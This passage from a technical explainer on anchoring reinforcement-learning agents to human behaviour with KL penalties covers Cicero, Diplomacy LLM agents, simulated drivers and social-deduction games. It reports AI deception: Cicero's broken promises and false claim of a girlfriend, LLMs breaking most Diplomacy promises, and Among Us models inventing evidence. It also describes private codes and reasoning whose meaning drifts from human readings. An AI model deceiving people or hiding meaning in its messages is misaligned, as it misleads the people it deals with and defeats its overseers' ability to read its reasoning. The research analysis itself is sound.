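The agent plans with this distribution for all players, but then chooses its own move using a fixed low $\lambda$, which was 0.0001 in most turns of the experiments. The other players don't know that the agent plays this way, so their simulated responses shouldn't depend on it. If the agent expected them to find the best joint plan, as DORA does, it would rely on cooperation that people don't offer. Using a high $\lambda$ for its own move would make it copy human errors.

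At $\lambda = 0.0001$, an advantage of 0.001 in expected score outweighs a 22,000-fold preference in the anchor policy, so the penalty does little to restrain the agent's own choices directly. It mostly keeps the agent's expectations about other people realistic, which gives the agent a reason to respect their conventions, because breaking them would lower its score.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent called BRBot to exploit the plain imitation policy, with no penalty for departing from that policy itself. The imitation policy blunders more than people do, so the best response to it can depend on mistakes that people won't make.

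### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues trained their main agent, Diplodocus, with DORA's self-play procedure but used DiL-piKL to compute the policies. The human anchor stayed fixed throughout. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with $\lambda$ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with values of 0.0001 and 0.1.

They then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The players knew that a program was taking part but not which player it was. The table shows each agent's rank among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The ranking uses Elo, a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opponents.

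| Agent | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The margins are one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even clearly distinguish it from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than the uncertainty.

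In a separate test among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 15% for the version of DORA that had started from human games. But five of the eight fixed opponents in that pool also used DiL-piKL, which probably helped Diplodocus.

Three expert players also reviewed anonymized games. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most humanlike and the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low very weak. They said DORA misjudged how people would react and picked fights without the support to win them.

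One expert's comments on BRBot describe something close to pragmatic drift in its moves. The agent kept signalling to every other power that it wanted to cooperate, which the expert said made the signal uninformative. BRBot would still attack an apparent ally when it saw an opportunity. This resembles the negotiating agents that said "Deal" and then carried on bargaining. In both cases, the agents used a signal that people use to commit themselves, but didn't act as if they were committed.

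Meta's Cicero, which also negotiates in English, uses piKL to plan its moves.

### Half an hour of human driving

Driving has the same problem with conventions, because a reward for reaching a destination doesn't favour either side of the road. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers on traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. They first trained an imitation policy $\tau$ on 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained the driving policy $\pi$ through self-play, rewarding each car for reaching its goal and applying a small penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, the forward direction.

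The drivers were tested in 10,000 new scenes. In one test, the same policy drove all the cars. In the other, it drove one car while the rest replayed their recorded human paths.

| Training | Copies of itself: reached goal, collided | Human recordings: reached goal, collided |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2%, 14.1% | 44.0%, 14.4% |
| Self-play | 85.7%, 8.9% | 67.4%, 27.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 86.7%, 6.4% | 76.3%, 14.7% |

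Ordinary self-play performed well until the other cars behaved like people, which tripled its collision rate. The penalty prevented nearly half of those collisions. It also cut the average distance from the recorded human paths by about 60% on the training scenes, while lowering the share of cars that reached their goals by only about 1%. The anchor drove poorly, so training on the reward must have corrected many of its faults.

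Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data the anchor requires. They ran up to 20 billion steps of self-play, equal to about 63 years of driving, and varied the amount of human driving data used for the anchor. The table shows the results against human recordings. A car succeeds if it reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

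| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. A leading imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. But the anchored cars left the road more often than the unanchored ones, so with 30 minutes of data the overall success rate hardly changed. The recorded cars also can't react, so the test doesn't show how live drivers would interact with these agents.

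Such a small amount of data may be enough because self-play teaches the cars to drive, and the anchor only has to favour one workable convention over another. A language has far more conventions, at least one for every word, so half an hour of conversation would probably not anchor a language model in the same way.

Cornelisse and colleagues also describe driving agents by Chang and others that used a much larger anchor, trained on all 500,000 scenes in the Waymo collection. During the agents' training, pedestrians and cyclists followed recordings of humans, so it is hard to tell how much of the human likeness came from the anchor.

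### Language models as anchors for planning

Many tasks have no recordings of people doing them. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) instead derived the anchor from a language model. A person describes in ordinary words how the agent should play, and the language model turns this instruction into a preference among the available actions. Reinforcement learning then favours policies close to that preference. Hu and Sadigh tested the method in Hanabi, where an instruction can select one of several equally good signalling conventions. The anchor reflects the language model's interpretation of the instruction, which may differ from what people actually do.

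*The Consensus Game*, a 2023 paper by Jacob and others, applies the piKL idea to a language model's answers. A model can write an answer to a question or judge an answer it is shown, and the two often give conflicting results. The paper treats them as players in a game, a generator and a discriminator. The generator is told to give a correct or an incorrect answer, and the discriminator guesses which instruction the generator received. Both earn a reward when the guess is right.

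The reward alone would let the players settle on any code, including one in which "Paris" signals a wrong answer to a question about the capital of France. A KL penalty therefore keeps each player close to the probabilities the language model gave before the game. The program searches for an equilibrium under this penalty and uses the resulting policies to rank the candidate answers. If the model strongly favoured the same false answer in both roles, the penalty would favour it too.

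## Cicero: supervised dialogue steered by a planner

Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private before they write their orders. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model pretrained on internet text and fine-tuned it by maximum likelihood on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. Cicero's planner learned partly from self-play, but the language model that writes its messages was not trained on game reward.

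Cicero's developers point to earlier agents, including the negotiators of Lewis and colleagues, whose language became uninterpretable in self-play. Simulating conversations during self-play would also have taken an enormous amount of computation. So the planner's self-play used only boards and orders, and the game's score affects Cicero's messages in just two ways. The planner picks the moves a message should be about, and filters block some finished messages, partly because of their effect on the expected score.

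This division of labour resembles the latent-action model of Zhao and colleagues, in which one part picks a code and a decoder turns it into English. Cicero's code, called an intent, is a readable list of orders for the sender and the recipient. The message generator assigns each message $y$ a probability $p(y \mid x, z)$, where $z$ is the intent and $x$ contains the conversations so far, the board, recent orders and the sender's skill rating. During play, Cicero always sets the rating to the highest of five levels so that the generator imitates the better players.

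### One turn of negotiation

On each turn, Cicero goes through these steps:

1. A network trained on human games predicts every player's orders from the board and from Cicero's own conversations. This is the anchor policy $\tau$.
2. The planner uses piKL to shift those predictions toward orders that would serve each player well. It does this separately for each opponent, because Austria can't react to something that Cicero told France in private.
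3. Cicero picks the orders it intends to play.
4. It picks orders to propose to the recipient, which completes the intent.
5. The generator writes candidate messages for that intent.
6. Filters remove bad candidates, and Cicero sends one of the rest.
7. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, it plans again. At the deadline, it submits its latest orders.

In step 3, Cicero chooses the single action with the highest value of

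$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \ln \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

where $u_i$ is its expected score and $\pi_{-i}$ is the predicted play of everyone else. Since $\tau$ depends on the dialogue, the second term favours orders that fit what Cicero has said.

In step 4, the program considers only orders that are reasonably likely under both the planner's prediction for the recipient and a model of what people tend to propose. From these, it picks the orders that are best for Cicero. The model of proposals steers the choice away from intents that were rare in the generator's training data. Zhao's team suspected that rare inputs were also the problem with their continuous codes. Hostile intents still caused problems, because people who are about to attack rarely say so.

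In one example from the paper, Cicero plays France and offers to end its fighting with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an English retreat with about 85% probability, so it pulls back its fleet and starts moving its armies off the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees only on condition that France vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

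The planner also makes Cicero less easily swayed by false messages. In a test position described in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the imitation model predicted a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium, although England had not agreed, and the model gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat them as evidence of one. Planning corrects this because it also considers whether the move benefits England.

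### Inferring intents for human messages

The human messages weren't labeled with intents, so the researchers had to infer them. The orders a player eventually submitted are a poor guide, because the player may have been lying or may have changed plans later in the conversation. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict orders from dialogue and used its predictions as labels.

To reduce the influence of lies, the researchers removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judged by how likely a message such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn. To deal with changes of plan, they cut off each conversation at the message being labelled, then added invented messages in which both players said they had entered their orders, so that the model would predict the orders as if the two had just agreed.

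On 194 messages the researchers labelled by hand, a basic model's predicted orders included the ones discussed in the message 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and removing the suspicious turns raised it to 97%.

Two expert players then rated messages from three versions of the generator in 126 situations. The ratings are for messages before filtering.

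| Generator receives | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| Dialogue and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| Dialogue, game state and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

With intents, 12 more of the 126 messages fitted the plan, but only four more fitted the board. The experts were co-authors of the paper and had picked the situations for being interesting, though they didn't know which version had produced each message. Perplexity hardly changed between the first two rows, even though the share of messages that fitted the board rose by 22 percentage points. As in Lee and colleagues' translation game, likelihood was a poor guide to whether a message was right.

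### The filters

The first filter removes nonsense. The researchers made faulty messages from human ones by swapping place names, changing numbers and negations, or masking half the words and having a model fill them in without seeing the game. They trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from faulty ones. If any classifier gives a high enough probability that a candidate is faulty, the program discards it.

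On 362 messages annotated by experts, this filter caught 83% of the nonsense. Of the 1,448 messages used to set its thresholds, 24% were nonsense. The filter caught 90% of that nonsense but blocked 63% of all the messages, so about two-thirds of the messages it blocked were sensible. About 6% of the messages it let through were still nonsense. In the league games, the filter blocked 53% of candidate messages.

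A filter this strict could leave only bland remarks like "ok", which are rarely wrong. The researchers checked for this and found that the median message length fell by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. A simpler filter that rejected any message with a very unlikely word did make messages shorter and less specific.

Filtering also keeps the language close to the generator's, much as reranking does. If half the candidates pass in a given situation, no message can become more than twice as likely as before, so the KL divergence is at most 0.69 nats.

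The second filter checks a message against its intent. The program estimates the probability of Cicero's planned orders from the conversation, first without the candidate message and then with it. If the message lowers that probability by more than 0.005, the program discards it. In a test on 1,013 messages, 20 of which contradicted their intent, the filter caught 65% of the contradictions and blocked 24% of the other messages. An expert who reviewed the blocked messages from five simulated games found that most were not clear contradictions, but thought the dialogue was better without them.

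The third filter estimates how a message would affect Cicero's expected score. Since Cicero's intent contains its real plans, a message might warn a victim of an attack. The program takes eight candidates, predicts how the recipient would play after reading each, and computes the expected score of Cicero's planned orders against that play. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, it discards the worst three and picks one of the other five at random. When experts had a preference, they chose an accepted message over a rejected one 62% of the time.

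The game's reward only weakly affects which messages Cicero sends. The program picks at random from the best five of eight candidates, which can make a message at most 1.6 times as likely as it would be without this selection. Always sending the best one could make a message up to eight times as likely. The researchers say they chose this rule to avoid the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

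Simple rules handle other faults. Cicero doesn't repeat a message word for word within a turn, and it avoids sending several very short messages in a row, because the generator imitates its earlier messages and can get stuck in a dull style. The researchers also blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", that tended to lead to invented claims about personal life or the website.

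The researchers didn't measure how much the intents and filters add to Cicero's score against people. In simulated games against six imitation agents, Cicero averaged 32.0% with both, 35.8% without the nonsense filters, and 35.5% with neither intents nor filters. Imitation agents respond to the number of friendly messages and hardly at all to their content, so a version that blocks fewer messages does better. They concluded that such games may be an unreliable test of dialogue.

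### Forty games in a league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its 82 opponents didn't know a program was playing. It sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. One player said after a game that an account might be a bot, but Bakhtin and colleagues found no messages sent during play in which anyone seemed to believe this.

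The supplement also measures cooperation by counting how often per game one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. Cicero took part in 2.6 such moves per game. The orders it had planned before talking would have produced 2.1, so negotiation increased cooperation. The human players averaged 3.5.

### Strong tactics, weaker persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Cicero's messages help it win. They first ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. These three sent either ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old human games. The best condition yielded about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, a difference well within the error, while playing France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more.

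They then ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero. The copies held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games by chance, and they won 20. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven countries.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people for their planned moves before each negotiation and used Cicero's intents as its planned moves. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient hadn't planned the move but then made it. They counted a commitment as broken if a player promised or agreed to a move and then didn't make it.

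| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as likely to take a suggestion from another person as from Cicero. Distrust may explain part of the gap, because these players knew programs were in the game and became fairly good at spotting them. They also lied to Cicero more often. By their own account, 273 of their messages to it (about 5%) were lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people (2%).

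The figures for broken commitments are less reliable, because only about half of the cases that the automatic detector flagged were real. They suggest that Cicero kept its word at least as well as people did, yet people marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These marks are weak evidence of actual lying, since people correctly identified just five lies by other people.

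### Whether Cicero deceived

Bakhtin and colleagues say that planning made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partner". They base this on its design, in which the generator always receives the orders that Cicero plans to play at that moment, and no step plans a lie.

The survey *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this using messages from Cicero's games. It accuses Cicero of premeditated deception, broken deals and bald-faced lies. In one case, Cicero attacked Russia despite an agreement and, when Russia's player asked why, said it had expected Russia to betray it first. In another, it led a player to believe it was a person with a girlfriend.

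Both accounts can be largely right, because the design allows false messages without a plan to lie. The generator sometimes contradicts its intent, as it did in 9 of the 126 rated messages, and the second filter misses about a third of such contradictions. Cicero can also make a sincere promise and then change its plan. Its promises only weakly constrain its moves. Even if they make one set of orders 1,000 times more likely than another under the anchor policy, Cicero will play the other set if that raises its expected score by more than 0.021. Its planner considers only how dialogue affects the current turn, so it ignores the trust Cicero would later lose by breaking a promise.

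Promises about future turns are even less tied to Cicero's plans. To save time, Cicero plans only the current turn and fills in the later part of each intent with what people would typically do. It can therefore promise an action for next year that its planner has never evaluated. To the other player, this would look the same as a deliberately false promise.

The claim about a girlfriend can't have come from the planner either, since an intent contains only orders. People mention such things in online games, and the generator learned from their messages, so in this case the anchor to human language was the source of the falsehood.

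The third filter is harder to reconcile with the designers' description. It can block a message that would reveal an attack, so the victim may receive only harmless remarks. Those remarks can all be true, but the program has selected them based on how it expects the recipient to respond.

The rest of the dispute is about what counts as deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues count it as deception when a player changes plans without telling another player, even if no harm was meant, because the other player is left with a false belief. By that standard Cicero deceived people, though probably no more often than they deceived each other. *AI Deception* also claims that deceit helped Cicero win. The self-play tests suggest that tactics mattered far more, but those tests included no people to deceive.

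*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's reward model to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

### Diplomacy agents since Cicero

Many later agents are general-purpose language models that were not trained on Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and prompts a model for messages and then for orders. Models with as few as 24 billion parameters could finish full games. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant of the game set in ancient China, each with a prompt that describes its state's character.

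Playing the game never changes such agents' weights, so its reward doesn't train their messages. Their English comes from general pretraining and whatever training the developer added afterwards, rather than from Diplomacy players' messages. That later training often includes reinforcement learning, and any drift from human language it caused would carry over into the game.

Other projects do train models for Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues describe two of them as attempts to improve playing ability. Richelieu learns through self-play, and *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to make strategic decisions.

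An untrained model also has no separate planner to supply an intent, so the model itself has to keep its messages consistent with its orders. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in four models' messages and check them against the orders that followed. The share of promises broken ranged, on average, from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

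These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages. They may also overstate betrayal, because a failure to act counted as a broken promise. The models often got support orders wrong, so some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. Three versions of the judge that differed only in how randomly they sampled their answers also agreed only moderately.

In apparent contrast, *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that more than 98% of models' negotiation messages matched their stated objectives. But a message can match a model's stated objective and still promise a move that the model doesn't make. *SPIN-Bench* also found that most models lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators.

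Talking didn't always help the stronger models. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on Duffy's scale when neither could send messages, but by an insignificant 0.65 points when both could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory.

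## Why anchored, fluent sentences can still change meaning

Cicero made false promises in good English, and a model trained with a KL penalty can do the same. This is possible because the penalty compares how likely two models are to write a message, while the message's meaning depends on how people connect it to a situation. Whether the penalty can detect a change in that connection depends on the reference model's input. Some projects use a general language model, $p(m)$, which assigns a probability to a message $m$ without any information about what it describes. Others use the pretrained speaker, $p(m \mid x)$, which also receives the thing described, $x$.

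### A reference that doesn't see the subject

In the game of Havrylov and Titov, the average penalty was the sum of the mutual information, which is what messages reveal about the input, and the distance of the overall mix of messages from English. To derive this split, let $\bar\pi(m)$ be how often the policy writes $m$ overall, averaged over all inputs, and multiply and divide by it inside the logarithm:

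$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(m \mid x) \,\|\, p(m)) = \mathbb{E}_{x,m}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(m \mid x)}{\bar\pi(m)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_m\!\left[\ln \frac{\bar\pi(m)}{p(m)}\right] = I(m; x) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, p)$$

If there are $N$ equally likely inputs, the average penalty is the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p)$ over all of them, divided by $N$. If the speaker reorders its messages so that it describes each input the way it used to describe a different one, the sum contains the same $N$ terms in a different order, so the penalty is unchanged. A listener that learns the new order earns the same reward as before.

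Suppose a speaker tells a partner whether a ball is red or blue, and both colours are equally common. The general language model gives "the red one" and "the blue one" a probability of 0.5 each, while the pretrained speaker names the right colour 98% of the time.

| Speaker | Penalty against p(m) | Penalty against p(m∣x) |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the right colour | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Always names the wrong colour | 0.69 | 3.91 |
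| Picks a colour at random | 0 | 1.27 |

A penalty measured against the general language model is exactly the same for a speaker that consistently lies as for one that tells the truth. Only a speaker whose messages are useless avoids the penalty entirely.

Havrylov and Titov describe their game with this kind of penalty as a version of a variational autoencoder, a system that compresses an input into a code and then reconstructs the input from it. The language model takes the place of the prior, which describes how often each code should occur. An autoencoder can use any code that its decoder can read. They also note that the game's loss is a bound on the mutual information between image and message. The reward therefore pushes mutual information up while the penalty pushes it down, and neither determines what a word refers to. The success rate and omission score they measured for the penalized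 messages would also be the same if the words had consistently swapped meanings.

Word frequencies give some protection when inputs are not equally likely. If 80% of the balls are red and the language model expects "red" 80% of the time, the truthful speaker has a penalty of 0.50 nats and the lying speaker has a penalty of 1.33. Codebreakers use letter frequencies in the same way, but the method fails for words that are about equally common. A real network would also have difficulty learning an arbitrary reordering of thousands of photographs, because similar pictures produce similar internal features, but exchanging two colour words everywhere is a much simpler change.

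A fluent message can also be about the wrong subject. Lee and colleagues give an invented example in which "democracy is a political system" is a valid way to say "2 elephants and 1 lion" if the only constraint is that messages be good English.

### A reference that does

The pretrained speaker makes the colour swap expensive, but most situations have many true descriptions. Suppose it considers five true captions of a scene equally likely, and the policy always sends one of them as a private signal. The divergence is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 nats. Over 25 tokens, this is 0.06 nats per token, about a sixth of what Ziegler and colleagues allowed for their positive continuations. (For a caption of four tokens, it is 0.4.)

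In the two-image game of Lazaridou and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a signal that turns a guess into a certainty raises the average score by 1 point. That gain exceeds the penalty for the signal at any $\beta$ below 0.62.

A code that distinguishes only two cases can require even less KL divergence. The agents could agree that captions beginning with "Mike" mean the brighter picture and all others mean the darker one. If two of the five captions begin with "Mike", choosing only from those two gives a KL divergence of 0.92 nats, and choosing only from the other three gives 0.51.

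The split from the previous section of the argument also returns in a new place. A policy often has information that its reference lacks. In the two-image game, the rerankers receive both pictures, while the captioning model receives only the target $x$. Call the other picture $d$, and let $\bar\pi(m \mid x)$ be the policy's average over all the pictures that might accompany $x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \mid x}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(m \mid x, d) \,\|\, p(m \mid x)) = I(m; d \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi(m \mid x) \,\|\, p(m \mid x))$$

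A penalty against the captioning model would therefore depend on how much the choice of caption reveals about $d$, regardless of how. With five equally likely captions, the penalty would be $\ln 5$ for choosing the only caption that mentions a crown because the other picture has no crown. It would be the same for choosing "Mike has a hat" under a private agreement, although only the first choice would help a human listener.

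### Captions that people wrote

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether private meanings would appear even if every message was fluent and true. In their product-of-experts reranker, they replaced the captioning model's samples with up to five captions that people had written for each target scene. This anchor is stricter than a KL penalty because the speaker can only send sentences that people wrote.

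The listener learned alongside the speaker. Each agent had a ResNet, a pretrained network that converts pictures into vectors. The researchers first kept both ResNets frozen, then trained the speaker's on the game, then trained both. The table gives the share of correct picks.

| Parts trained on the reward | Trained partner | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
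| Reranker and speaker's ResNet | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Reranker and both ResNets | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

The partner was less accurate than people at first but more accurate by the end. Clearer captions can't explain this, because they would have helped people too. The fall in human accuracy is less certain than the partner's gain. If each figure comes from 400 judgments, as in the researchers' main comparison, the fall is just under two standard errors.

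The reward-trained speaker had good captions to choose from. In a separate check with 50 rounds, one person saw both scenes and chose from the human captions, and another person then found the right scene 97% of the time. With a caption chosen at random, people were right 81% of the time. So the speaker's choices helped human readers more than random captions did, but it often sent a less helpful caption when a clearer one was available.

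One of these rounds produced "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. Lazaridou and colleagues compare the agents' private meaning for the sentence to the "conceptual pacts" that people form when they repeatedly discuss the same things and settle on their own names for them. Training both ResNets probably makes such pacts easier to form, because the two agents can learn to detect the same small visual details.

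### A model that reads its own working

A reasoning model is in a similar position, because it writes working $z$ and then uses it to produce an answer $y$. The measure of drift that Sullivan and Koller use, the forward KL from human language $P$, splits into wording and use:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P(z, y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(z, y \mid x)) = \mathrm{KL}(P(z \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(z \mid x)) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,\mathrm{KL}(P(y \mid x, z) \,\|\, \pi(y \mid x, z))$$

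Sullivan and Koller argue that the second part can grow while the first stays small. On problems that people usually get wrong, humanlike working leads to a wrong answer. They conclude that if a model writes such working but answers correctly, the working no longer means what it would mean to a person. The model might instead be ignoring its working. They tested for this and report that their models did use their working, but the experiments were on school maths, which people can solve.

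Sullivan and Koller also tested whether other models could follow the working. They cut each solution off at ten points, hid the question, and asked three other models to guess the solution's final answer from the working alone. In a second version, the readers were models of the same type, trained in the same way from different random seeds. For the two types of model that had to learn something new, the reward-trained versions were worse at guessing answers from each other's working than the supervised versions were. This suggests that the runs drifted in different directions, which fits the idea that many codes earn the same reward. The models were trained with DAPO, which normally has no KL term, so the results don't show whether a penalty would have kept the working readable across runs.

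### Making a change of meaning costly

A conditional reference discourages wrong words only if the pretrained speaker can describe the situations in the task. It also does not determine which of several true sentences the policy chooses, or why. Raising $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, suppresses helpful choices as well as those that carry a private meaning.

A grounding loss can separate the two kinds of choice if it compares scenes. If the loss scored only how well a caption fits the target, "Mike has a hat" would get the maximum score. If it scored how well the caption picks the target out of the pair, the same caption would get a probability of 0.5 because it fits both scenes, which is 0.69 nats worse than a caption that fits only the target. The speaker could still send private signals through its choice among captions that fit only the target, but a person who missed the signal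 would still find the right scene. However, this score inherits the errors of the model that computes it, and it works only for things the model can observe.

If the listener is frozen, the speaker gains no reward by giving "hat" a new meaning, because the listener never learns it. The speaker can still exploit mistakes that the frozen listener already makes, and such listeners overestimated how well people would understand some of Lazaridou's speakers. Freezing the listener is also impractical when it has a lot to learn about the task, as in games where no player can interpret the discussion at the start.

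### Language models that train together

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play a game of this kind, a text version of *Among Us*, without using any human dialogues from it. Four crewmates do tasks around a small map while an imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, each surviving player speaks twice, using up to 20 tokens per turn, and then the players vote on whom to eject. The players are copies of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A KL penalty keeps them close to the original model, given the same game history.

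This reference is conditional in form, but the model identified the imposter with only 20% accuracy before it was trained on the game. Anchoring to it could therefore keep messages close to English but do little to favor true accusations over false ones.

Two other signals tie the discussion to the facts of the game. After every message, the program asks each living crewmate who the imposter is. A supervised loss trains the crewmates to name the right player, $q$. The crewmate who just spoke is rewarded for the change in their beliefs:

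$$r = B_t - B_{t'}, \qquad B_t = \sum_k \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k)$$

Here $\tau_t^k$ is everything crewmate $k$ has seen by time $t$, and $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. With both signals, the crewmates won about twice as often as with reinforcement learning and the KL penalty alone. Most of the improvement came from the supervised loss.

When the researchers set the penalty too low, the models produced random tokens after a few iterations. In a separate failure, when all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes stopped talking and produced only a line break on each turn. Silence had come to mean "I am a crewmate", so they voted out whoever spoke, which only the imposter did, and at first they won nearly every game. A KL penalty does little to prevent this because a line break is ordinary text. If the reference model starts a turn with a line break 5% of the time, staying silent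 adds 3 nats of KL divergence per turn.

Sarkar and colleagues solved this by freezing one crewmate after it had learned to identify imposters. Because the frozen crewmate did not adapt to the others' habits, an arrangement that needed everyone's participation stopped working.

Even with the frozen crewmate, the others often made up evidence to persuade their teammates to vote for the real imposter. The speaking reward is the same for a falsehood as for an equally convincing fact. In one sample discussion, the body was Purple's, but Green announced that Red had killed Blue. Blue, who was alive, spoke next and accused Red. The group then voted out Red, who was the imposter. Sarkar and colleagues found that merely naming a player tended to attract votes against that player, so listeners may have reacted to the name and largely ignored the rest of the sentence.

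The researchers checked the messages by reading them. They also trained new imposters specifically to beat the crewmates, but the crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games, so their discussions did not depend on a naive opponent. However, the researchers do not report how many statements were true or false, which they could have determined by comparing the messages with the game's records. No people played with the trained crewmates.

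Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, measured the effects of messages more systematically. They trained with GRPO, whose standard form includes a KL penalty, but didn't compare different penalties. In one test based on the hidden-role game Avalon, other models voted on a proposed team, read a message from the trained model and voted again. After training, the final vote went the intended way more often for all five models tested, with gains of 10.6% to 21.3%.

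The voters in that test didn't learn, so they couldn't have formed a private agreement with the speaker. But a change in their votes doesn't show that they understood the message as a person would. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a message might change votes through evidence, repetition, confidence or a weakness of the particular model reading it.

They then trained one policy to play every member of a team. Its reward combined correct beliefs about hidden roles with success in moving votes and other events in the game. It penalized badly formatted output and illegally revealing secret information, but not false statements. As the villagers in nine-player Werewolf, the policy won between 72% and 96% of games against nine different models, but its teammates were always copies of itself. DORA also did well among copies of itself in Diplomacy, but did poorly with other partners. Replacing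 one villager with a person or an unfamiliar model would test more directly whether the messages make sense outside the team.

Zhang and colleagues also collected blind ratings of complete games on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score for influence and coordination rose from 1.54 before training to 2.70 after, while the score for humanlike play rose from 1.64 to 2.00, an increase that was not statistically significant. The raters could see everyone's role and the villagers' private beliefs and intentions, so they could work out what a message was for even if its wording was unclear, whereas a real teammate would have only the message. It is also unclear how many of the raters were human, because the paper describes them as invited participants but also mentions an automated evaluator.

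## What the penalty does and does not prevent in RLHF

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to keep the text fluent and to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Many of the answers that people judged come from the reference model, and for similar answers, the reward model's score (the proxy reward) is a fair guide to the quality people want (the true reward). The score may mean little for answers unlike any that the raters saw. Ziegler and colleagues also collected fresh judgments and retrained the reward model while the policy was learning. This was important for summaries but made no difference to the style tasks, and it made the system much more complicated, whereas a KL penalty is simpler to use.

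### Measuring over-optimization

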